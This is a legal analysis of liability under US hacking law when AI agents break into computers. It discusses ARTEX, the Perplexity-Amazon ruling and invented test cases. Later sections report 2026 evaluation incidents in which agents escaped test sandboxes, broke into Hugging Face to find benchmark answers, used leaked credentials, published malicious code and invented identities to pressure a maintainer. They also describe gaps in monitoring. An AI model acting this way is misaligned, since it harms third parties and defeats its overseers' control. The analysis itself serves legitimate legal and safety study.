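# Who is liable when an instructed AI agent breaks into a computer: lessons from the law of dual-use hacking tools

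## The tools, the parties and three test cases

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks through tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents can now find weaknesses in other people's computer systems and use them to break in. Sometimes an agent does this because a person told it to, and sometimes it does so while doing a task unrelated to hacking or during a test of its abilities. In each case, a court may have to decide who is liable for the break-in: the company that trained the model, the business that runs the agent, or the person who gave the instruction.

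The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *Autonomous Hacking*, a July 2026 advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, found no case on criminal liability under the CFAA for a break-in by an autonomous agent. But courts and prosecutors have long experience with the closely related dual-use tool, a program with substantial lawful and unlawful uses. How far the rules for those tools apply to hacking agents depends on how similar the two are.

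### What the tools do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner meant to prevent. An exploit is the code, or the series of steps, that takes advantage of the flaw. An exploit framework collects working exploits for known flaws and runs them against a chosen target. In Metasploit, the best-known example, the user picks an exploit from a catalogue, enters the target's network address, chooses a payload (the code that will run if the exploit works) and starts the attack. If the target still has the flaw, the payload runs and often gives the user a command line on the target machine.

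A remote access tool, or RAT, lets a person control one computer from another. One part of the program runs on the controlled machine and the other on the controller's. The controller can watch the screen, copy files and start programs, and many RATs can also record keystrokes or switch on the camera. A help desk might use a RAT to repair an employee's laptop in another city, while a thief might use one to read a stranger's banking password as she types it.

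*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes a penetration test as one in which skilled professionals try to break systems so that defenders can repair the weaknesses before criminals find them. The testers' tools include scanners that list the machines on a network and the flaws in each, password crackers that try enormous numbers of guesses, and programs such as Cobalt Strike that imitate an intruder who is already inside. Criminals also use Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, which are both maintained by commercial companies.

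It is hard to design a tool that is useful for lawful work but not for crime. A penetration test proves little unless the attack works, so the tester needs a real exploit. An administrator with 5,000 office computers and a spy both want a remote support program that installs itself silently. Even evading antivirus software has an honest use, because a company that wants to know whether it would notice a competent intruder has to hire people who act like one. The tester differs from a criminal in having the owner's permission, which nobody can determine from the code.

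### What an agent adds

A person using an exploit framework still has to plan the attack by reading the scan, judging which flaw is worth trying, picking the exploit and thinking of another approach when it fails. An agent takes over that work. The model receives a goal in ordinary language and writes a command. A surrounding program runs the command and passes the output back to the model, which writes the next command. This can continue for hours if necessary.

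ARTEX is an open-source penetration testing framework that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), it turns high-level goals in natural language into machine commands and then needs little human input. It contains no AI model of its own and calls external ones. Its author said it was for authorized testing. Since at least August, it has let criminals with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. In some cases, they went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. One campaign took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

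*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the more measured view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that these frameworks exploit no new weaknesses and give the typical attacker no tools he lacked before. They make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The fall in required skill still matters a good deal for liability, because it brings in users who could not have carried out the attack themselves and may not know which steps the agent took. Courts rarely had to consider such users in the older cases.

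The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the British government's model evaluators on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also gives reasons for caution: the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

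Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record in *SoK* and found that, by October 2025, agents could discover, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, later matched them at discovery and confirmation. Independent firms checked 1,752 findings from one restricted model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and upheld 90.6% of them. Of the four skills the review rates, all but patch writing can serve both attackers and defenders. Disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack has not noticeably shortened, so the damage may come well after agents gain these skills.

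AI hacking ability is also advancing fast. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a leading model can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models beat that trend. A model can reach "Critical", a danger threshold for hacking that OpenAI applies to its own models, by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model at that threshold.

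### The parties

The developer trains a model and supplies it to others, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The operator is the business that runs an agent on that model and sets its tools, permissions and supervision. The user gives the agent its instruction. The victim is the person or organisation whose computer the agent enters.

One party can hold several of these roles. An intruder who installs ARTEX on a rented server is both operator and user, and the model behind it may come from a developer on another continent who has never heard of him. ARTEX's creator does not fit neatly into any of the four roles. He did not train a model or run an attack, and he most resembles the maker of a traditional hacking tool. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that he denied any responsibility for crimes committed with the tool.

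### Crime, tort and precedent

A crime is a wrong against the public. A prosecutor brings the case, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and asks for a punishment such as prison or a fine. A tort is a wrong against a particular person or business. The injured party sues, need only show that the claim is more likely true than not, and asks for damages (money to cover the loss) or an injunction (an order to stop). One break-in can be both. The CFAA itself makes hacking a crime and, as Alston & Bird explain, also lets victims sue if their loss or damage meets the statute's threshold. Tort law applies even where no statute covers the matter. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that, for this reason, it will largely govern the frontier of AI development until regulation catches up.

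Most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty state of mind (mens rea). These states are, roughly from most to least blameworthy, intent (meaning to bring the result about), knowledge (being aware that it is practically certain), recklessness (seeing a serious risk and taking it without justification) and criminal negligence (missing a serious risk that a reasonable person would have seen). The CFAA's unauthorized access offences require intent or knowledge. The tort of negligence requires only conduct that falls short of reasonable care and causes harm to someone whom the defendant had a duty to protect. A person can therefore owe the victim money without having committed the crime.

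More than one person can be guilty of the same crime. The principal commits it, and an accessory helps or encourages him. US federal law punishes the accessory as a principal, but the prosecutor has to prove the accessory's own mens rea, not just that the help was useful.

A past case's authority depends on who decided it and how. In the United States and England, an appeals court's ruling on a question of law binds the courts below it. For example, a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, binds federal trial judges in those states. A judge in New York may find the ruling persuasive but is free to disagree. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and a jury's verdict settles only the facts of one dispute. In Germany, a judgment formally binds only the parties, with narrow exceptions, though lower courts usually follow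 the Federal Court of Justice.

A guilty plea carries less weight than any of these rulings. The defendant admits the charge and gives up the trial. A US federal judge has to check that the admitted facts amount to the offence, but neither side disputes that they do, and an appeals court seldom gets to examine the prosecutors' legal theory. The defendant may also have pleaded guilty for reasons that have little to do with the law, such as a shorter sentence or the cost of a trial. A plea is decent evidence of how prosecutors read a statute and of what one judge accepted, but it doesn't bind later courts to read the statute that way in someone else's case. Many US prosecutions of people who made or sold hacking tools ended in pleas, so there are many more convictions than binding rulings.

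### Three test cases

The following three cases are invented, though each has relatives in the events of 2026.

**Case one.** The owner of an online furniture shop tells an agent to break into a rival's server and bring back the customer list. He knows he has no permission. The agent scans the server, finds an unpatched flaw, writes an exploit and copies 40,000 customer records. The owner could not have done any of this himself and never looks at the commands. He subscribes to the agent through an operator, which runs it on a developer's hosted model. Neither company knows of the request when it comes in. The rival has to pay for an investigation and letters to its customers.

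**Case two.** The purchasing manager of a restaurant chain asks an agent to collect a supplier's current wholesale prices, which the supplier shows only to customers who log in. The agent comes across the password of one of the supplier's sales staff in a collection that thieves have posted online, logs in with it and copies the price list. The manager receives a spreadsheet and does not know where the figures came from. She neither suggested using someone else's login nor ruled it out, and the operator, which gave the agent a browser and a command line, had set no rule about it. The case is realistic. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, and Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most got in by basic means, including the reuse of exposed credentials.

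**Case three.** A developer tests the hacking skill of an unreleased model on a simulated network. The developer's engineers have switched off the model's refusals and left the internet connection open so that the agent can download tools. The agent gets stuck, finds a flaw in a server owned by a small software firm with no connection to the test, enters it and copies files, apparently looking for the answer. Nobody told the agent to leave the simulated network, and nobody was watching the run live. The developer is also the operator and the user, and the software firm has a bill for the clean-up.

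Case three has the closest real counterparts. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The British AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in the Institute's own testing that month. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer refused the code, and the Institute found no resulting harm. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. It was the operator and user but had not trained the models, whose developers were Anthropic and OpenAI. In case three, a single party fills all three roles.

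### Where the comparison with tools may fail

The most obvious difference is probably who chooses the means. Metasploit runs the exploit the user selected against the address the user entered. In case two, the manager chose the goal, and the agent found a way to reach it that she might have refused if asked. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such unsanctioned behaviour "genie behavior". The AI Security Institute says of its own incident that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and that the deception emerged as a by-product of the task. This difference doesn't apply to every attack. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs in the criminal campaigns the FBI described in December 2026, so those look much more like case one.

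A second difference is generality. An exploit framework exists to attack computers, with or without permission, and a court can learn something about its maker's purpose from its features and advertising. The model in case one can also write letters and plan holidays. Ramakrishnan calls such models "polymathic" and "protean" because the same model can serve as a speaker, a tool or an agent across many fields. They have so many lawful uses that a court can learn very little about any one sale from the fact that such uses exist. This applies to the model more than to the software around it. ARTEX is as specialised as any older hacking tool, even when it calls a general-purpose model.

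Suppliers also differ in how much control they keep after release. Someone who publishes a program for download has little control over it afterwards. ARTEX's creator took the code off GitHub on October 8, 2026, but of the 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels reported by ThreatRoundup, 7,596 were first seen after that date (researchers and legitimate testers run some of them). A developer that hosts its model can refuse a request or watch an account, because every instruction passes through its own computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Developers of open-weight models don't have this control once a model has been downloaded, and the FBI found that models from China's DeepSeek,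 which publishes its weights, were dominant on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled.

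## Who accesses the computer: the agent, its user or its maker

The part of the CFAA that fits most break-ins punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) points out that, until recently, the parties in these cases argued almost entirely about authorization. It was usually obvious who had accessed the computer, because someone had done it at a keyboard. With an agent, the user states a goal, the developer's model picks the steps, and the operator's machine may be the one that contacts the victim's, so any of the three might be the person who "accesses" the computer.

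Who accesses the computer affects how much a prosecutor has to prove. The person or company that accesses it is the principal, and anyone else is usually guilty only if they knowingly helped with the crime or agreed to it. That is usually hard to prove against a developer that has never heard of the user, so a developer has a lot to gain from a ruling that someone else accessed the computer.

The CFAA doesn't define "access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case mainly about authorization, the Supreme Court took the word to mean entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as its files, folders or databases. California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), defines access much more widely, to include gaining entry to a computer, instructing it, communicating with it, or causing input to it. The act also covers a person who "causes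 to be accessed" a computer that he doesn't access himself.

A separate CFAA provision punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a program or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. This offence does not depend on access, so if an agent wiped a server, a prosecutor could charge its user without proving that anyone accessed it. The meaning of access matters in the three test cases because they involve copying information.

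### A shopping agent at Amazon

A dispute about shopping was the first case in which an appeals court considered whether an agent's actions count as access. Perplexity, an AI startup, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can carry out tasks on websites. In this report's terms, Perplexity is the agent's operator.

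EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, describes what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find a coffee grinder on Amazon. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it. The Assistant, which also runs on the user's computer, examines the page and sends information about it to Perplexity's servers along with the user's instructions. Perplexity's AI systems determine the next step and send back an instruction. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon. The user's password stays on the user's computer. Perplexity's servers determine many of the steps but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

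Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that it would not permit Perplexity's AI products in its store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called the user-agent string. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity chose not to use this string to disclose that an agent was active, a disclosure that would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and the CDAFA.

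On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. She accepted that Amazon's customers had given the Assistant permission, but held that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon itself had not given permission. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

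### The Ninth Circuit's argument

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The opinion, by Judge Milan D. Smith Jr., holds that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, so the panel did not decide whether any access was authorized.

The panel first considered whether Perplexity itself had contacted Amazon's servers. On the evidence so far it had not, since only the user's browser exchanged messages with them. But Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers played an active part by directing the Assistant through password-protected pages. So the panel also asked whether Perplexity was using the Assistant as its own tool to access Amazon's computers.

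On that second question, the panel relied partly on the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The panel read "whoever" as requiring a person and called the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That reading excludes the agent but not Perplexity, because the definition of "whoever" that the panel cited expressly includes companies. The panel still had to choose between the company and its customer. It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions do not, "by themselves", amount to gaining entry.

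The result depends on this choice of the user over the company, which is probably the weakest step in the argument. Both direct the Assistant in some sense, since the user decides that she wants a coffee grinder and Perplexity's model determines where to click. The panel had good reasons to give the user's part more weight, because she has the account, she starts the task, and her computer makes the connection. But the ordinary meaning of "enter" does not require a court to choose the person who set the goal over the company whose model controlled the steps.

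The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil suit like Amazon's, because the CFAA's words mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, everyone who asked it to buy something might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. The panel doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution under a law against hacking.

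But treating the user as the one who accesses the computer does not protect her from liability. If a court later found that Amazon's ban on agents removed her authorization, she would be the principal. In a comment on his blog below McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users. The panel addresses this only in a footnote, which says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

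The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The panel accepted that the CDAFA may define access more broadly, but said the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access. This is hard to reconcile with the statute's wording, because a company whose servers determine the next click arguably does "cause input" to Amazon's computers, even if the click passes through a customer's browser.

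### How far the ruling goes

The panel kept its decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled only on the meaning of access under the two hacking statutes, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the existing record. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims. Wu notes that it also left open whether a provider's control over its agent could, on different evidence, amount to gaining entry. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only what Amazon was likely to prove. Amazon could still build a better record in the trial court.

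Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the panel had failed to defer to the trial judge's factual findings and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. It also warned that website owners would lose the ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" entering their secure systems. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on September 10 and left the August ruling in place.

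### Suppliers whose systems made the connection

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts and messages from several social networks in one place. With its users' consent, it entered their Facebook accounts and used them to send promotional messages. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power kept accessing the accounts. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored that data on its servers. Once Facebook had refused, Power's continued access violated the CFAA.

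Power's customers had consented, as Perplexity's had, and both companies ignored a clear refusal. The panel in *Perplexity* distinguished the older case because it dealt mostly with authorization and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. The facts also differed, since Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform, while everything the Assistant did passed through the customer's browser.

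The panel also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers when it collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) places the Assistant between the two precedents because it was more active than BrandTotal's extension but, like the extension, did not involve the company's servers contacting the website's.

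*WhatsApp v. NSO Group* resembles an AI break-in much more closely. NSO, an Israeli company, sells governments spyware called Pegasus, which can take over a phone and copy its contents. In 2019 Pegasus reached about 1,400 phones through a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature. The attacks used a modified WhatsApp program, built by NSO, that sent specially made messages through WhatsApp's servers to the target phones. NSO maintained that its government customers operated Pegasus and chose the targets. WhatsApp's lawyers answered that the customer only entered a phone number and NSO's system did the rest.

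In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton, of the district court that later heard Amazon's case, ruled NSO liable under the CFAA and the CDAFA and for breach of contract. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. That October the judge cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

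A user who gives a phone number to Pegasus is much like the furniture shop owner in case one, who names a rival and leaves the rest to software. Yet the judge held Pegasus's supplier liable as an intruder in its own right. Her ruling does not bind other judges and predates any Ninth Circuit statement about agents, but it shows that a supplier can be a principal even when the customer picks the victim.

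| Dispute | Who chose the goal | Whose system contacted the victim's | Who accessed it, according to the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* | Power, with its users' consent | Power's | Power (the court assumed this) |
| *NSO Group* | NSO's government customers | The system NSO had built | NSO |
| *Perplexity* | The user | The user's browser | The user |
| Case one | The user | The operator's | No court has decided |

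### Whose permission counts

The argument about access reflects a disagreement over who decides which software may visit a website. The ACLU (2026) and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in their brief that when a service acts at a user's request, on information the user may see, the user is the one acting for the purposes of the CFAA, not the service. They worried that if a cease-and-desist letter were enough to make an automated tool criminal, a platform could use one to stop research it disliked by the journalists and academics who study large platforms with such tools. The brief cites a survey of 167 researchers which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected, and that fear of being sued was a common reason.

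EFF was concerned about software developers. It feared that Amazon's theory would let site owners forbid password managers and screen readers for blind users, since these also change how a person interacts with a website. It pointed out that Facebook had threatened the makers of a small alternative browser under hacking laws in 2020.

Amazon argues that a customer's permission is not the site's permission. A bank's customer may enter the vault room to open her own deposit box, but she cannot authorize a stranger to go in for her after the bank has barred him. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Power Ventures* as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their credentials. Amazon also has a practical reason for its position, since it has to deal with the damage if an agent misbehaves inside its systems, and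 it can't easily screen agents that present themselves as ordinary browsers.

The Ninth Circuit has not always sided with the website on this. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for Oracle's own licensees, in a way that Oracle's terms prohibited. The court found no violation of the CDAFA, because the licensees were entitled to the materials and only the method of downloading broke the terms. Wu relies on this case and notes that Amazon's own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", completes purchases on other retailers' sites.

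The case for treating the agent as the user's tool is persuasive for shopping and research, but much weaker for a break-in, because the arguments for it all assume the user has a right to the information. The furniture shop owner has no right to his rival's customer list, so an agent acting for him has none either. EFF's broader claim, that simply providing a tool for access cannot create CFAA liability, would apply to exploit frameworks as well as browsers. That claim is probably correct if it means the supplier is not liable as the person who enters, but it does not rule out liability for helping.

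### Should liability depend on network routing?

Many agents work differently from Comet. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, carries out tasks on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides, so the website receives its requests from the company's machine. Ropes & Gray and Cooley warn that a court might treat this as access by the company. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit.

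As the advice to avoid direct connections shows, a test based on routing could let a company escape liability by moving a small part of its software, without making anyone safer. Two agents could receive the same instruction, use the same model and copy the same files, but their operators' liability would differ because one sent its requests through the customer's laptop. The test does fit the idea that access means entry, and server logs can usually show which machine made the connection. It also gives companies a rule they can follow when they design a product.

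Ordinary hacking cases also suggest that routing cannot be the only test of who accesses a computer. Intruders often attack through rented servers or other people's hijacked computers, and nobody doubts that they access the victim's machine, even though their own computers never connect to it directly. The owner of the rented or hijacked machine does not become an intruder merely because it sent the traffic, since that is not enough to prove that the owner intentionally accessed anything.

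Courts have faced this problem in other fields. Goldman compares *Perplexity* with the 2008 *Cablevision* case, in which customers remotely operated a video recorder on the cable company's equipment. The appeals court held that for copyright purposes the customer who pressed the button made the copy, although the company owned the machine. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), by contrast, Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. On Goldman's reading of unclear facts, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses to get around blocks. Goldman suspects that courts will now examine how much a provider helps its users, and that beyond some undefined point they will treat the provider as the one acting.

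Wu proposes asking whose purposes the agent was serving. An agent carrying out its user's task would presumptively have the user's access rights, wherever its server is. The provider would become a separate accessor only if it used the session for its own ends, such as collecting data for a commercial project. For shopping agents, this test is better than one based on routing because it gives the same answer for local and hosted agents. It also fits *Power Ventures* fairly well, since Power was using its members' accounts to advertise itself. It fits *NSO Group* badly, because NSO's customers were pursuing their own surveillance, and under Wu's test NSO might count as a mere extension of them.

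A better explanation of *NSO Group* is that the supplier chose the system to attack and designed the way in. NSO studied WhatsApp, built a modified version of WhatsApp's program and sold it as a way into phones. Power likewise built its service to work inside Facebook. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model has not chosen a target or designed a particular break-in. On this view, a court should treat routing as one piece of evidence about control, alongside who selected the target, who devised the method and who could have stopped it. The Ninth Circuit's reservation about a provider's control leaves room for this approach, though it would give less certainty than a routing test. It would also make *Perplexity* a closer case, because the company kept its agent running on a site whose owner had objected by name.

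### The furniture shop and the restaurant chain

In case one, the shop owner is the clearest candidate for principal. He named the target, asked for a break-in and knew he had no permission. If the agent is a tool, he cannot defend himself by saying that the agent did it, just as a person who runs Metasploit cannot blame the software. Going through the operator's server shouldn't help him either, just as using a rented machine doesn't help an intruder. Federal law also treats as a principal anyone who wilfully causes another to do an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. A prosecutor could use that rule if a judge thought the operator's computer had, strictly speaking, done the accessing.

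The developer in case one plays almost the same role as Perplexity's servers did. Its model receives text describing what the agent has found and sends back the next command, while another party's machine contacts the victim. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning therefore protects the developer quite well against a claim that it accessed the rival's server. The operator has less protection, because its machine made the connection. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and the operator did not know about the request. Unless it built the agent to break into companies like the rival, it looks more like the owner of the rented server than like NSO.

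Case two is much harder. The purchasing manager asked for a supplier's prices, and the agent logged in with a stolen password. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that she accessed the supplier's system, since she set the task and the agent was her tool. But Perplexity's customers had their own accounts and asked for ordinary purchases on a site they were allowed to use. The manager never chose to use the stolen password, and she might have been appalled to learn of it. The panel's worry about turning ordinary users into criminals applies to her at least as strongly as to Amazon's shoppers.

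Wu's test doesn't settle who accessed the system. The agent was carrying out the manager's task, so the provider wasn't pursuing a project of its own, but the manager had no right to a salesman's account that the agent could inherit. The operator's server may have made the connection, but the operator didn't choose the password either. A court could decide that the manager accessed the system and still acquit her because she never intended to enter it without permission. It could not find the agent guilty, so it is quite possible that there was an unauthorized entry but nobody committed the crime.

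## Criminal intent when the agent chose the break-in

The CFAA makes a break-in a crime only if the person or company behind it had a guilty state of mind. When someone hacks by hand, the hacking is usually good evidence of intent, because people rarely write and run an exploit by accident. A break-in by an agent is much weaker evidence of its user's intent, because the user may have asked for something different. The agent's own intent can't substitute for the user's, since the law has no way to convict an agent.

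### What each offence requires

Five of the offences in GovInfo's official text, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, could apply to a break-in by an agent. Section 1030(a)(2), which punishes obtaining information through intentional unauthorized access, fits the three test cases best. It applies even if the defendant did not plan to sell the information or hurt anyone. The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally one year in prison, but it rises to five years if, for example, the defendant acted for commercial advantage.

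Section 1030(a)(4) covers fraud. The defendant must access the computer "knowingly and with intent to defraud" and obtain something of value by doing so. The offences in section 1030(a)(5) concern damage, which the act defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A thief who copies a file without altering the original has probably not caused damage in this sense.

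| Provision | Conduct | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Obtaining information through unauthorized access | Intent | None |
| (a)(4) | Obtaining something of value through unauthorized access | Knowledge | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program or command that damages a computer | No access needed, but the sending must be knowing | Intent to damage |
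| (a)(5)(B) | Damaging a computer through unauthorized access | Intent | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Causing damage and loss through unauthorized access | Intent | None |

Both (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) require intentional access, and the recklessness in (a)(5)(B) relates only to the damage. Suppose a student breaks into her university's server to read the exam questions and crashes it. She is guilty under (a)(5)(B) if she saw the risk of a crash and ignored it, and under (a)(5)(C) even if the risk never occurred to her. An engineer whose badly configured program gets into the same server and crashes it is guilty of neither offence, however careless he was, because he never intended to access the server.

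The word "intentionally" probably applies to the lack of authorization too. When Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, a Senate committee said it wanted to punish deliberate unauthorized access, not mistaken or careless access. The Supreme Court read a drug statute similarly in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which requires prosecutors to prove that a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorized. On that approach, a person who honestly believes that her agent has permission to enter a system is not guilty of hacking it.

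### The civil claim

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" sue the violator for compensation or an injunction. The victim has to show one of five kinds of harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The others are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating a break-in and restoring the system, so a few days of a forensic consultant's time may be enough to reach $5,000.

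A victim who sues needs less proof than a prosecutor but has to prove the same violation, including intent. In 2001, Congress added a sentence that rules out any suit under the subsection "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A victim therefore can't sue a developer under the CFAA for carelessly training or testing its model. The bar doesn't apply to claims under state negligence law.

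### The intrusions of 2026

ExploitGym is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, with 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models, including an unreleased research model, could hack. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking work and left off the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, except for a route for installing software.

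The agents got around the isolation, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used exposed logins for four accounts on other services. Most of the agents already had the correct flags but wrongly believed they needed more, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

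Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the breach the next day. During these tests, OpenAI was not running the systems it uses to check models' written reasoning for misconduct. It later estimated that the current version of those systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

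OpenAI had warning signs before the attack. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unapproved message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage and the company opened a security incident, but the leaders who handled it did not understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. During the attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked login was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. These notes are evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew only if someone there read them, although they might look like a confession if a person had written them.

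OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models had been looking for flags in simulated networks. They kept their safety training but ran without the usual misuse classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

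In the most serious incident, a made-up target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. It recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to gain further access. In the remaining incident, an internal research model broke into a company's web application, realised that it had no connection to the exercise, and stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the activity.

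In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, says that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, it would probably have been a crime under the CFAA. That seems right. The agents entered someone else's computers without permission and took information, so the main thing missing from a crime is a person who intended it.

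### Can anyone hack by negligence?

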